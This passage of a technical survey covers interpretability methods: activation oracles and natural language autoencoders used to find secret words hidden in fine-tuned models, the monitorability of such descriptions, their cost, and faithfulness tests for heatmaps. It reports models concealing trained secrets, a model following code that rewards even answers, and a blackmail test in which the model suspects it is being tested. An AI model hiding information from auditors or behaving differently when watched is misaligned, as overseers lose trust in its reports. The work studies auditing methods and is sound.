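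They asked each of four oracles 6,000 such questions and compared ways of measuring its confidence. The last three columns show the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Confidence the oracle wrote | Agreement among 20 answers | Probability of the chosen word |
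|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' reports of their own confidence were useless. The one for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than other words from the list. When restricted to the 20 words on the list, the oracles got a third to a half of these cases right, so they had more information than their free-text answers showed.

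An auditor who can't list the possible secrets can still ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers that at least eight out of ten samples agreed on left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right.

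Bauer and colleagues also tried to make the training questions harder to answer from nearby text. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part and asked about the second. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their new set of tests, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often invented details. How accurate an oracle appears also depends on the measure. On questions about flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no", but the relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the cases correctly 83% of the time.

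Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles surprisingly did worse when trained on activations from the model under investigation than when trained on those from a related model. They trained some oracles on the original Qwen3-8B and others on copies with secret words. In the clearest case, oracles trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

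A simple classifier could still find the secret in the activations of the oracles that failed to name it. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of an oracle's middle layers also made the secret word more likely. The oracles may have learned to disregard the secret because it was present throughout training but did not help answer the training questions. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret.

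### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what an activation contains nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Their method works as follows:

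1. The researchers take an activation, h, from one layer of the model at one token and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a fine-tuned copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description without seeing h and produces an estimate, ĥ.
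4. The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so training started with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each snippet of text, Claude listed what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries.

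The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty limits how far its style drifts from that of the summaries. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions by ordinary regression.

The usual measure of success is the explained variance:

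1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the explained variance is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, explained variance was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

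The two copies could have developed a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the explained variance rose, but this did not happen with the summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the descriptions' meaning.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

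Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description has any connection with what a model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the word had appeared.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

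steering direction = (activation rebuilt from the edited text) − (activation rebuilt from the original text)

They then scaled this direction and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). This suggests the description captured something that affected the rhyme. However, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme. The reconstruction may have been too imperfect, or the plan may have been stored partly at other tokens or layers.

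The steering might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so in a second experiment the edit didn't mention the possible answers. The prompt asked for an odd number but included code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference between the two versions made the model give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

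Šekrst and Geld give a weaker interpretation, which is that the steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They are right that steering shows a causal link with the answer but does not settle whether the original activation was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

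### Why a false description can reconstruct well

In the horse network, the photograph (0.5, 1) gives hidden activations of (1.5, 1.5). Suppose a verbaliser describes them as "a faint horse and a clear tag". A reconstructor that converts "faint" to 0.5 and "clear" to 1 can recover both activations exactly by repeating the forward pass.

Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "horse" and "tag" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The description becomes "a clear horse and a faint tag", which is false, but the reconstruction is still perfect. A person who took the words literally would calculate hidden activations of 1.5 and 0, a score of 1.5 and the answer "not horse", while the network's actual answer is "horse".

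*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this in general. Consistently swapping one text for another doesn't change any reconstruction score if the reconstructor reverses the swap. So no score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the text. The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders swap words like this, and starting their training from ordinary summaries makes it unlikely.

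Less extreme failures do occur. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers began training an autoencoder with deliberately implausible descriptions. Its final explained variance was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible. The normal version's rate was also very low, at 7.6%.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining its role. For example, "A faint horse and a clear tag" is true of the photograph and sufficient for a perfect reconstruction, but it leaves out the fact that the horse's two contributions to the score cancel out.

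### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how useful and accurate the descriptions are for the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. A language model that saw only a description correctly answered 79–86% of multiple-choice questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. Separately, a judge split each description into individual claims, compared them with the text, and found 76–93% of them unsupported or contradicted.

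In a related test, one source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader relying on it could therefore answer a question about the topic correctly and still get every name wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions of Claude's activations were more often right about the general theme than about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific claims by other methods. Audits that used the descriptions this way have had some success.

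Descriptions of a network's activations give a reader little help in telling a true account of a conversation from a similar false one. Denamganaï gave a language model several short accounts of a conversation, one true and the rest false in one or two details. With a description of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the language model closed only 12% of the gap between its score with an unrelated description and a perfect score. With a description of Gemma-3-12B's, it closed about 25%, and with the conversation itself, 92–100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

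The evidence is mixed on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning. But when Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Explained variance correlated with an index of confabulation at 0.78 to 0.96, although the index also counted faults in the writing. Training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, which may include an invented name of the right kind.

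### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward also gives no credit for some useful information. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero. The reconstructor has to produce a single direction, so its average squared error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for the description, though it is true and informative.

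The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify "right". The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels, so a description that rules out possibilities can increase the reward even if it leaves the average unchanged.

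| Model | Method | Correct answers about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
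| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without making the descriptions less useful for these questions. But most of their claims were still unsupported, because the new reward doesn't check them against the text either.

### Truth about the text and truth about the computation

Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that checking a claim against the source text does not establish whether it is true of the computation. At the line break in the couplet, nothing in the text supports a claim about a rabbit, so their judge would count it as confabulation, but the steering experiment suggests that the claim was at least partly right about what the model was preparing to write. A claim that the text mentions a carrot would pass the check even if the carrot had no effect on the rhyme.

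Experiments on models with secret words offer some evidence that the descriptions can contain information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, without further training, to 12 fine-tuned models with secret words. The descriptions named the secret at 14–27% of token positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original, which revealed the secret word for most of the models tested.

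Denamganaï asked a question closer to the reasons for an answer, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused it. Running Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read the descriptions recovered little of the information. An activation oracle, tested only on Gemma, did no better, but it was only asked to "Describe this text", and a direct question about the hint might have worked better. An auditor therefore can't rule out an influence just because a description doesn't mention it.

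## How much computing does each method need?

To describe every activation in a conversation, an auditor must train a verbaliser once for each model, then use more computing each time she generates descriptions. The other methods also divide their computing between preparation and use, but very unevenly. A relevance map needs almost no preparation, whereas tracing one answer to its training data may require a gradient for every training example.

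### One prompt and 7 billion weights

A common estimate puts a forward pass at two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Gradients for the input take two more, and gradients for the weights another two. With 7 billion weights and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a forward pass therefore takes

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations

The same rule gives the other costs:

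| Task | Operations | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance map of the prompt | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 2 |
| Deleting each token in turn | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 |
| Describing one activation in 200 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹² | 0.2 |
| Describing all 1,000 activations | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 200 |
| Gradients for a trillion training tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 3 billion |

On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the relevance map would take 0.07 seconds, the deletions 35 seconds and the training gradients 3.3 years, or 29 hours on 1,000 such chips. Computing the training gradients takes about as much work as one pass of ordinary training, which computes the same gradients.

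These figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention. For a typical model of this size, those comparisons add about 2% at 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens they would take more computing than everything else. The estimate for descriptions is too low in practice, because a chip generating one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The estimate for deletions is too high for most language models. Deleting the 900th token, for example, leaves the activations before it unchanged, so a program that reuses such activations can save about half the total work.

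### Relevance maps are slower than the count suggests

Gradient times input and relevance propagation both need one forward and one backward pass, but Lee and Millan Arias measured different speeds. On an image transformer, gradient times input produced 60 maps per second, while two versions of relevance propagation, AttnLRP and their own DynamicLRP, produced 6.0 and 9.7. The slower methods did better in a test that removed the most and least relevant parts of each picture. Both scored 1.46, while gradient times input scored about zero, hardly better than a random order.

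Slower methods were not always better. On VGG, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, produced 8.9 maps per second and scored 1.50, while DynamicLRP produced 22 and scored 1.77. Memory can matter as much as speed. On the image transformer, integrated gradients needed more than 12 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 for DynamicLRP and 0.96 for AttnLRP.

### Searching for an input

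Counterfactual search and activation maximisation share a formula:

cost = starting points × steps × (forward pass + backward pass + any generator passes)

Activation maximisation with 1,000 steps takes about as much computing as 2,000 forward passes. Lee and Millan Arias measured 157 plain gradients per second on VGG, and at that speed one picture would take about six seconds. Text takes more computing because each step also needs a forward pass for every candidate replacement. With a 20-token prompt, 300 steps and 100 candidates per step, the search would take 8.6 × 10¹⁵ operations on the model with 7 billion weights.

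For counterfactual photographs, running the generator can take up most of the computing. DiME starts at the 60th noise level and, at every step, removes the remaining noise one level at a time to produce a clean image. That takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 generator passes. Estimating the clean image in a single pass at each step reduces the total to about 60. MaskDiME does this, and Guo and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than thirtyfold.

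Used alone, the shortcut flipped only 55.2% of the answers and worsened the FID from DiME's 3.17 to 95.76. Stronger guidance from the classifier brought the flip rate back to 100%, but the FID was still 15.94. The FID fell below DiME's only when Guo and colleagues also confined the edits to sensitive regions.

A fast method may also produce many flips that mean nothing. Bender and Morik timed five methods on an Nvidia A100 chip. Dividing the time per picture by the share of flips that passed their check with a second classifier gives a fairer price for the blond-hair classifier:

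| Method | Pictures per second | Valid flips | Seconds per valid flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.01 | 20% | about 500 |
| ACE | 0.01 | 26.5% | about 380 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 92% | about 54 |
| FastDiME | 1.25 | 12% | 6.7 |
| DiDAE | 12.04 | 42% | 0.2 |

FastDiME uses the same single-pass estimate as MaskDiME. DiDAE, Bender and Morik's own method, does most of its computing in advance, by training an image decoder once for a general-purpose image encoder. It then edits the encoder's output directly, without gradients. DiDAE is the obvious choice for someone who needs thousands of pictures and can filter out the bad ones. For a single picture, SCE is worth the 50-second wait because it has a much better chance of producing a meaningful edit.

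Speed-ups measured in one laboratory may not hold in another. FastDiME is about 12 times faster than DiME going by Guo and colleagues' figures, but more than 100 times faster going by Bender and Morik's. Guo and colleagues processed five pictures at a time on an older chip, while Bender and Morik used the largest batch that fitted in memory.

### Searching the training data

The gradient of one training example has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for every example is impractical. An investigator using influence functions has to recompute the gradients for new queries or compress them.

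Grosse and colleagues recomputed them but shared the work among hundreds of queries. They compressed the query gradients by writing each matrix as the product of two thin ones, which makes a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers 64 times smaller. The influence scores hardly changed. EK-FAC was also about as accurate as LiSSA and, for several queries, orders of magnitude faster, because LiSSA repeats its iterations for each query. (The standard of accuracy here was the proximal Bregman response, not retraining.)

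Two other shortcuts made the results less faithful. Leaving out the Hessian lowered the accuracy, and the top training texts for a model with 810 million weights then had no noticeable connection with the queries. Searching only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with a query saved much computing, but it missed texts related to the query only in meaning.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) timed EK-FAC on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. Preparation took 1.17 hours and the pairwise calculation took 3.6 seconds. Leaving out the attention weights, as Grosse and colleagues did, shortened the pairwise calculation by a quarter, but preparation took almost as long and the accuracy score dropped from 0.61 to 0.52.

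TrackStar stores compressed gradients instead. Chang and colleagues computed them for 160 billion tokens with a model of 8 billion weights, which works out at about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. Training went through the text twice, so this was roughly half the computing used to train the model. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for all 365 million passages would fill 48 terabytes. Comparing a query with all of them then takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, less than four forward passes in the example above, but the computer also has to read all 48 terabytes.

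For small image classifiers, TRAK was both cheap and comparatively accurate. Park and colleagues give these times for one A100 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for each method:

| Method | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 20 models | 20 | 0.27 |
| TracIn | 60 | 0.06 |
| Datamodels, 5,000 models | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| Influence functions, Koh and Liang's version | 20,000 | 0.04 |

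Datamodels predict a model's output from the results of thousands of retrainings. On the large ImageNet collection, they took 525,000 minutes, or about a year, compared with two days for TRAK. With even more retraining, they can become more accurate than TRAK.

TRAK's advantage did not hold for large collections of text. Chang and colleagues used it to find sentences that stated a given fact, and scored it by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. It scored 0.401 when the collection contained 300 wrong sentences, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. They attribute the low score mainly to TRAK's choice of output function and to its not scaling gradients to the same length.

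Calculating influence on a small model and applying the results to a large one also saves computing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data affects models consistently across sizes, and uses TRAK scores for 80 million training examples to choose data for a model with 760 million weights. This approach may work well for choosing data in bulk, but it is riskier for explaining a particular answer. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, as models grew, the most influential texts went from sharing words with the answer to sharing its meaning.

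An investigator asking about a trait can avoid most of the gradient computation. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with influence functions, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. At those rates, a million examples would take 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with Vector Filter. Whether the faster methods are less accurate depends on the data, as Vector Filter's opposite results on real conversations and faulty mathematics showed.

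### The price of an exact derivative

MAGIC is much more accurate than any of these methods, but Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that each query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. When they removed a random 1% of the training data from CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a 0.96 correlation with the retrained model's losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gain comes from fixing the random seed and the order of the data.

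A hundred queries would take as much computing as 300 to 500 training runs. If only one set of documents is suspicious, retraining once without it takes less computing than using MAGIC. MAGIC is worthwhile when there are many possible sets to test, because one calculation predicts how removing any of them would change the chosen answer.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread the cost over 500 queries. One backward calculation through training can handle a weighted mixture of queries, so they measured a few mixtures and estimated the individual scores from them. The loss of accuracy was severe:

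| Backward calculations for 500 queries | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An investigator who has computing time for only 50 calculations may do better to compute exact scores for the 50 most important answers.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not make the gradient jump. Many standard training recipes fail this condition, and finding a smooth version can take some engineering work. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps and starting the calculation from there, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those early steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the running gradient overflows over a full training run, so the method can also fail for numerical reasons.

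### Paying for words

A self-explanation of 200 tokens takes a fifth of the computing of a forward pass in the example above, and it needs no preparation. An activation verbaliser takes far more computing to prepare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for 1.5 days (576 chip-hours) on reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B's autoencoder, not counting the summaries or the initial training on them. A finished verbaliser seems to work on closely related versions of a model, which would spread this computing across them, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

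Their verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, so the earlier estimate of 200 is optimistic. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million tokens of description, and they consider longer transcripts impractical. Describing only a sample of tokens takes less computing but can miss things. In one test of whether Claude would use blackmail, they described 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. The descriptions revealed suspicion of a test less often than the written responses did.

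With labels for single units, nearly all the computing is preparation. Suppose the model with 7 billion weights has 350,000 feed-forward units. Finding each unit's strongest activations in 100 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Labelling the units with a model of the same size, which processes 1,000 tokens of examples per unit, takes another 4.9 × 10¹⁸. The total is about four and a half hours on the chip assumed above, not counting any test of whether the labels are right. After that, explaining a prompt takes one forward pass to see which units are active.

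### Access and human time

| Method | Preparation | Cost per explanation | Access needed | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, gradient search | None | Two forward passes' worth per step | Weights | Steps and starting points |
| Counterfactual photograph | Training an image generator | 0.1 to 100 seconds | Usually weights | Generator passes |
| Relevance propagation | Rules for each operation | One forward and one backward pass | Weights | Length of the input |
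| Deletion | None | One forward pass per part | Answers only | Number of parts |
| Activation maximisation | None, or a generator | About 2,000 forward passes | Weights | Steps and candidates |
| EK-FAC | Fitting the curvature | A pass over the training data, shared by many queries | Weights and training data | Size of model and data |
| TrackStar | A gradient for every training passage | One gradient and a search | Weights and training data | Size of model and data; storage |
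| MAGIC | A smooth training recipe | Three to five training runs | The whole training process | Number of queries |
| Self-explanation | None | A few hundred tokens | Answers only | Length of the text |
| Activation verbaliser | Training two language models | About 500 tokens per activation | Weights | Number of activations |
| Unit labels | Labelling every unit | One forward pass | Weights | Number of units |

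A user who can only send prompts to a commercial model is limited to deletion, self-explanation and counterfactuals found by trial and error.

Reading the explanations can easily take longer than computing them. The 1,000 short descriptions in the example take seconds of arithmetic, but they total about 150,000 words, which take about ten hours to read.

Correcting a classifier with counterfactuals takes human judgement, because someone has to decide whether each edit changed the right feature. With ten kinds of edit, five classifiers and 20 pictures of each kind, a person would have to make 1,000 decisions. Bender and Morik group similar edits in advance, so a person labels only ten groups.

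## How can an explanation be tested when the true one is unknown?

Suppose a classifier correctly recognises a bird, but the heatmap highlights the sky behind it. The network may have relied on the sky, or the attribution method may have failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty network. Their catalogue of automatic measures draws on 362 publications and has 41 groups, sorted partly by the type of explanation and partly by the quality assessed, such as faithfulness or brevity.

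When researchers test faithfulness by intervening, their choice of what to change can decide which explanation looks best.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of their scores, highest first, and runs the network after each removal. If the highest-scoring parts are the important ones, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of output against parts removed. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the parts in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a large area is better.

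For the photograph (0.5, 1), LRP ranks the tag above the shape. Deleting the tag first takes the horse network's score from 3 to 0.5 to 0, while deleting the shape first gives 3, 3 and 0. Plotted against the share of parts removed, these scores give areas under the curves of 1 and 2.25. Insertion gives 2.25 for LRP's order and 1 for the opposite order, so LRP's ranking does better on both tests.

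But the curves depend only on the order of the scores. Scores of 1 for the shape and 2 for the tag would produce the same curves as LRP's 0 and 3, although they attribute a third of the output to the shape.

A more serious problem is that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test picture with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures with the same kind of gaps, accuracy was 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed largely because the pictures were unlike its training data. A steep deletion curve may also reflect this mismatch rather than the importance of the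 deleted pixels.

### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also takes the size of the scores into account:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in output − actual change in output)²

The average covers a chosen set of changes to the input. If the scores are shares of the output, removing a part should lower the output by its score, and reducing the part by a tenth should lower the output by a tenth of that score. The table compares three attributions for the photograph (0.5, 1), with the shape's score first. Lower values are better.

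| Changes tested | LRP (0, 3) | Shapley values (0.25, 2.75) | Single deletions (0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing either part | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Removing either part or both | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Reducing either part or both by a tenth | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |

Each attribution scores best in one row of the table. Infidelity is therefore informative only if it is measured on the input changes the user cares about, and a researcher who is free to choose the changes can often determine which attribution scores best. Large changes also bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

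### Changes the model knows from training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that tests use only changes the model was trained to handle, and it presents a model, Steerling-8B, built to meet this condition. During training, Steerling-8B has to restore masked tokens, and the masked share varies from none to all of them. Masking a token in a test therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on. The paper also limits edits to internal activations to values within the range the model normally produces or values it encountered in training.

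Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The proposal is less useful for explaining an existing model, because it requires at least some further training, which changes the model. Familiar masks also don't guarantee accurate scores. A model that has learned to fill gaps may infer a hidden word from its neighbours, so that masking the word has little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

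### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each picture, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

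On three large collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did no more damage than removing random ones, and usually less. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

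But ROAR measures a different network from the one being explained. Suppose every training photograph of a horse also has a tag. A new network trained without the tags can learn the horse's shape and still be accurate. ROAR would then suggest that the tag was unimportant, even though it determined every answer the original network gave. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information is a problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, because a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last copy of the information has been removed.

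A demonstration on artificial data in the ROAR paper shows how easily the question of whether a trained model uses a feature gets confused with whether a new model needs it. Only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which the paper presents as evidence for ROAR. But those 12 features contain noise that also affects the 4 informative ones, so the original model can use them to cancel that noise, and removing them does damage that model. ROAR correctly shows that a new model can do without them, which is a fact about the data.

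Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason for explanations' poor results under ROAR. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with strongly negative scores in place. In one photograph of a kite, such pixels lay on the kite, so a new network could still learn from them. The researchers therefore kept the highest-scoring pixels and removed the rest. They also adjusted only the network's final layer, which is about 100 times faster than retraining all of it and leaves the rest of the original network unchanged.

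In three small experiments with 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. Under the new tests, integrated gradients came first every time. The researchers treat this as evidence for the tests because theory led them to expect that order, but that argument assumes part of what the tests are meant to show. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and found that this barely separated the methods.

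ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), five attribution methods differed clearly on artificial data tables with known rules, but their ROAR scores on two real tables were within 0.01 of one another. This may be partly because that version of ROAR averaged each method's attribution scores over all the training data before removing anything, so it could not measure how well the method explained individual answers.

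### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned in training.

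Suppose the horse network's two output weights change from 1 and 1 to −1 and 1. Near the photograph (0.5, 1), the score becomes x2 − 2·x1, and gradient times input changes from (0, 3) to (−1, 1), so gradient times input passes the test. A method that only displays the input would fail because it would give (0.5, 1) both times.

Guided backpropagation failed in much the same way. Its pictures stayed nearly the same however many layers were random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions that affect the class score through the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of the object remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so black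 pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights are.

Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that passing the randomisation test proves very little, because a method that draws new random noise each time would pass. They also showed that units with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even a faithful heatmap should still partly resemble the original. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

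Failing isn't always conclusive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, which might be enough to change some heatmaps.

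### Methods disagree, and so do the tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show nine clearly different heatmaps for one photograph of a bird. They infer that some must be unfaithful, assuming that only one faithful attribution exists. The horse network's attributions differed because they measured different things, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many disagreements to unstated choices, such as the baseline, and want researchers to report those choices.

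The LATEC benchmark shows that the tests disagree too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 17 methods to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface). They scored the results with 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks, where 1 is best. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs. LRP attention combines relevance with a transformer's attention weights.

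| Method | Best rank, photographs | Worst rank, photographs | Average, photographs (17 methods) | Average, point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 11 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 17 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| LRP | 1 | 16 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| LIME | 9 | 17 | 14.7 | 5.2 |

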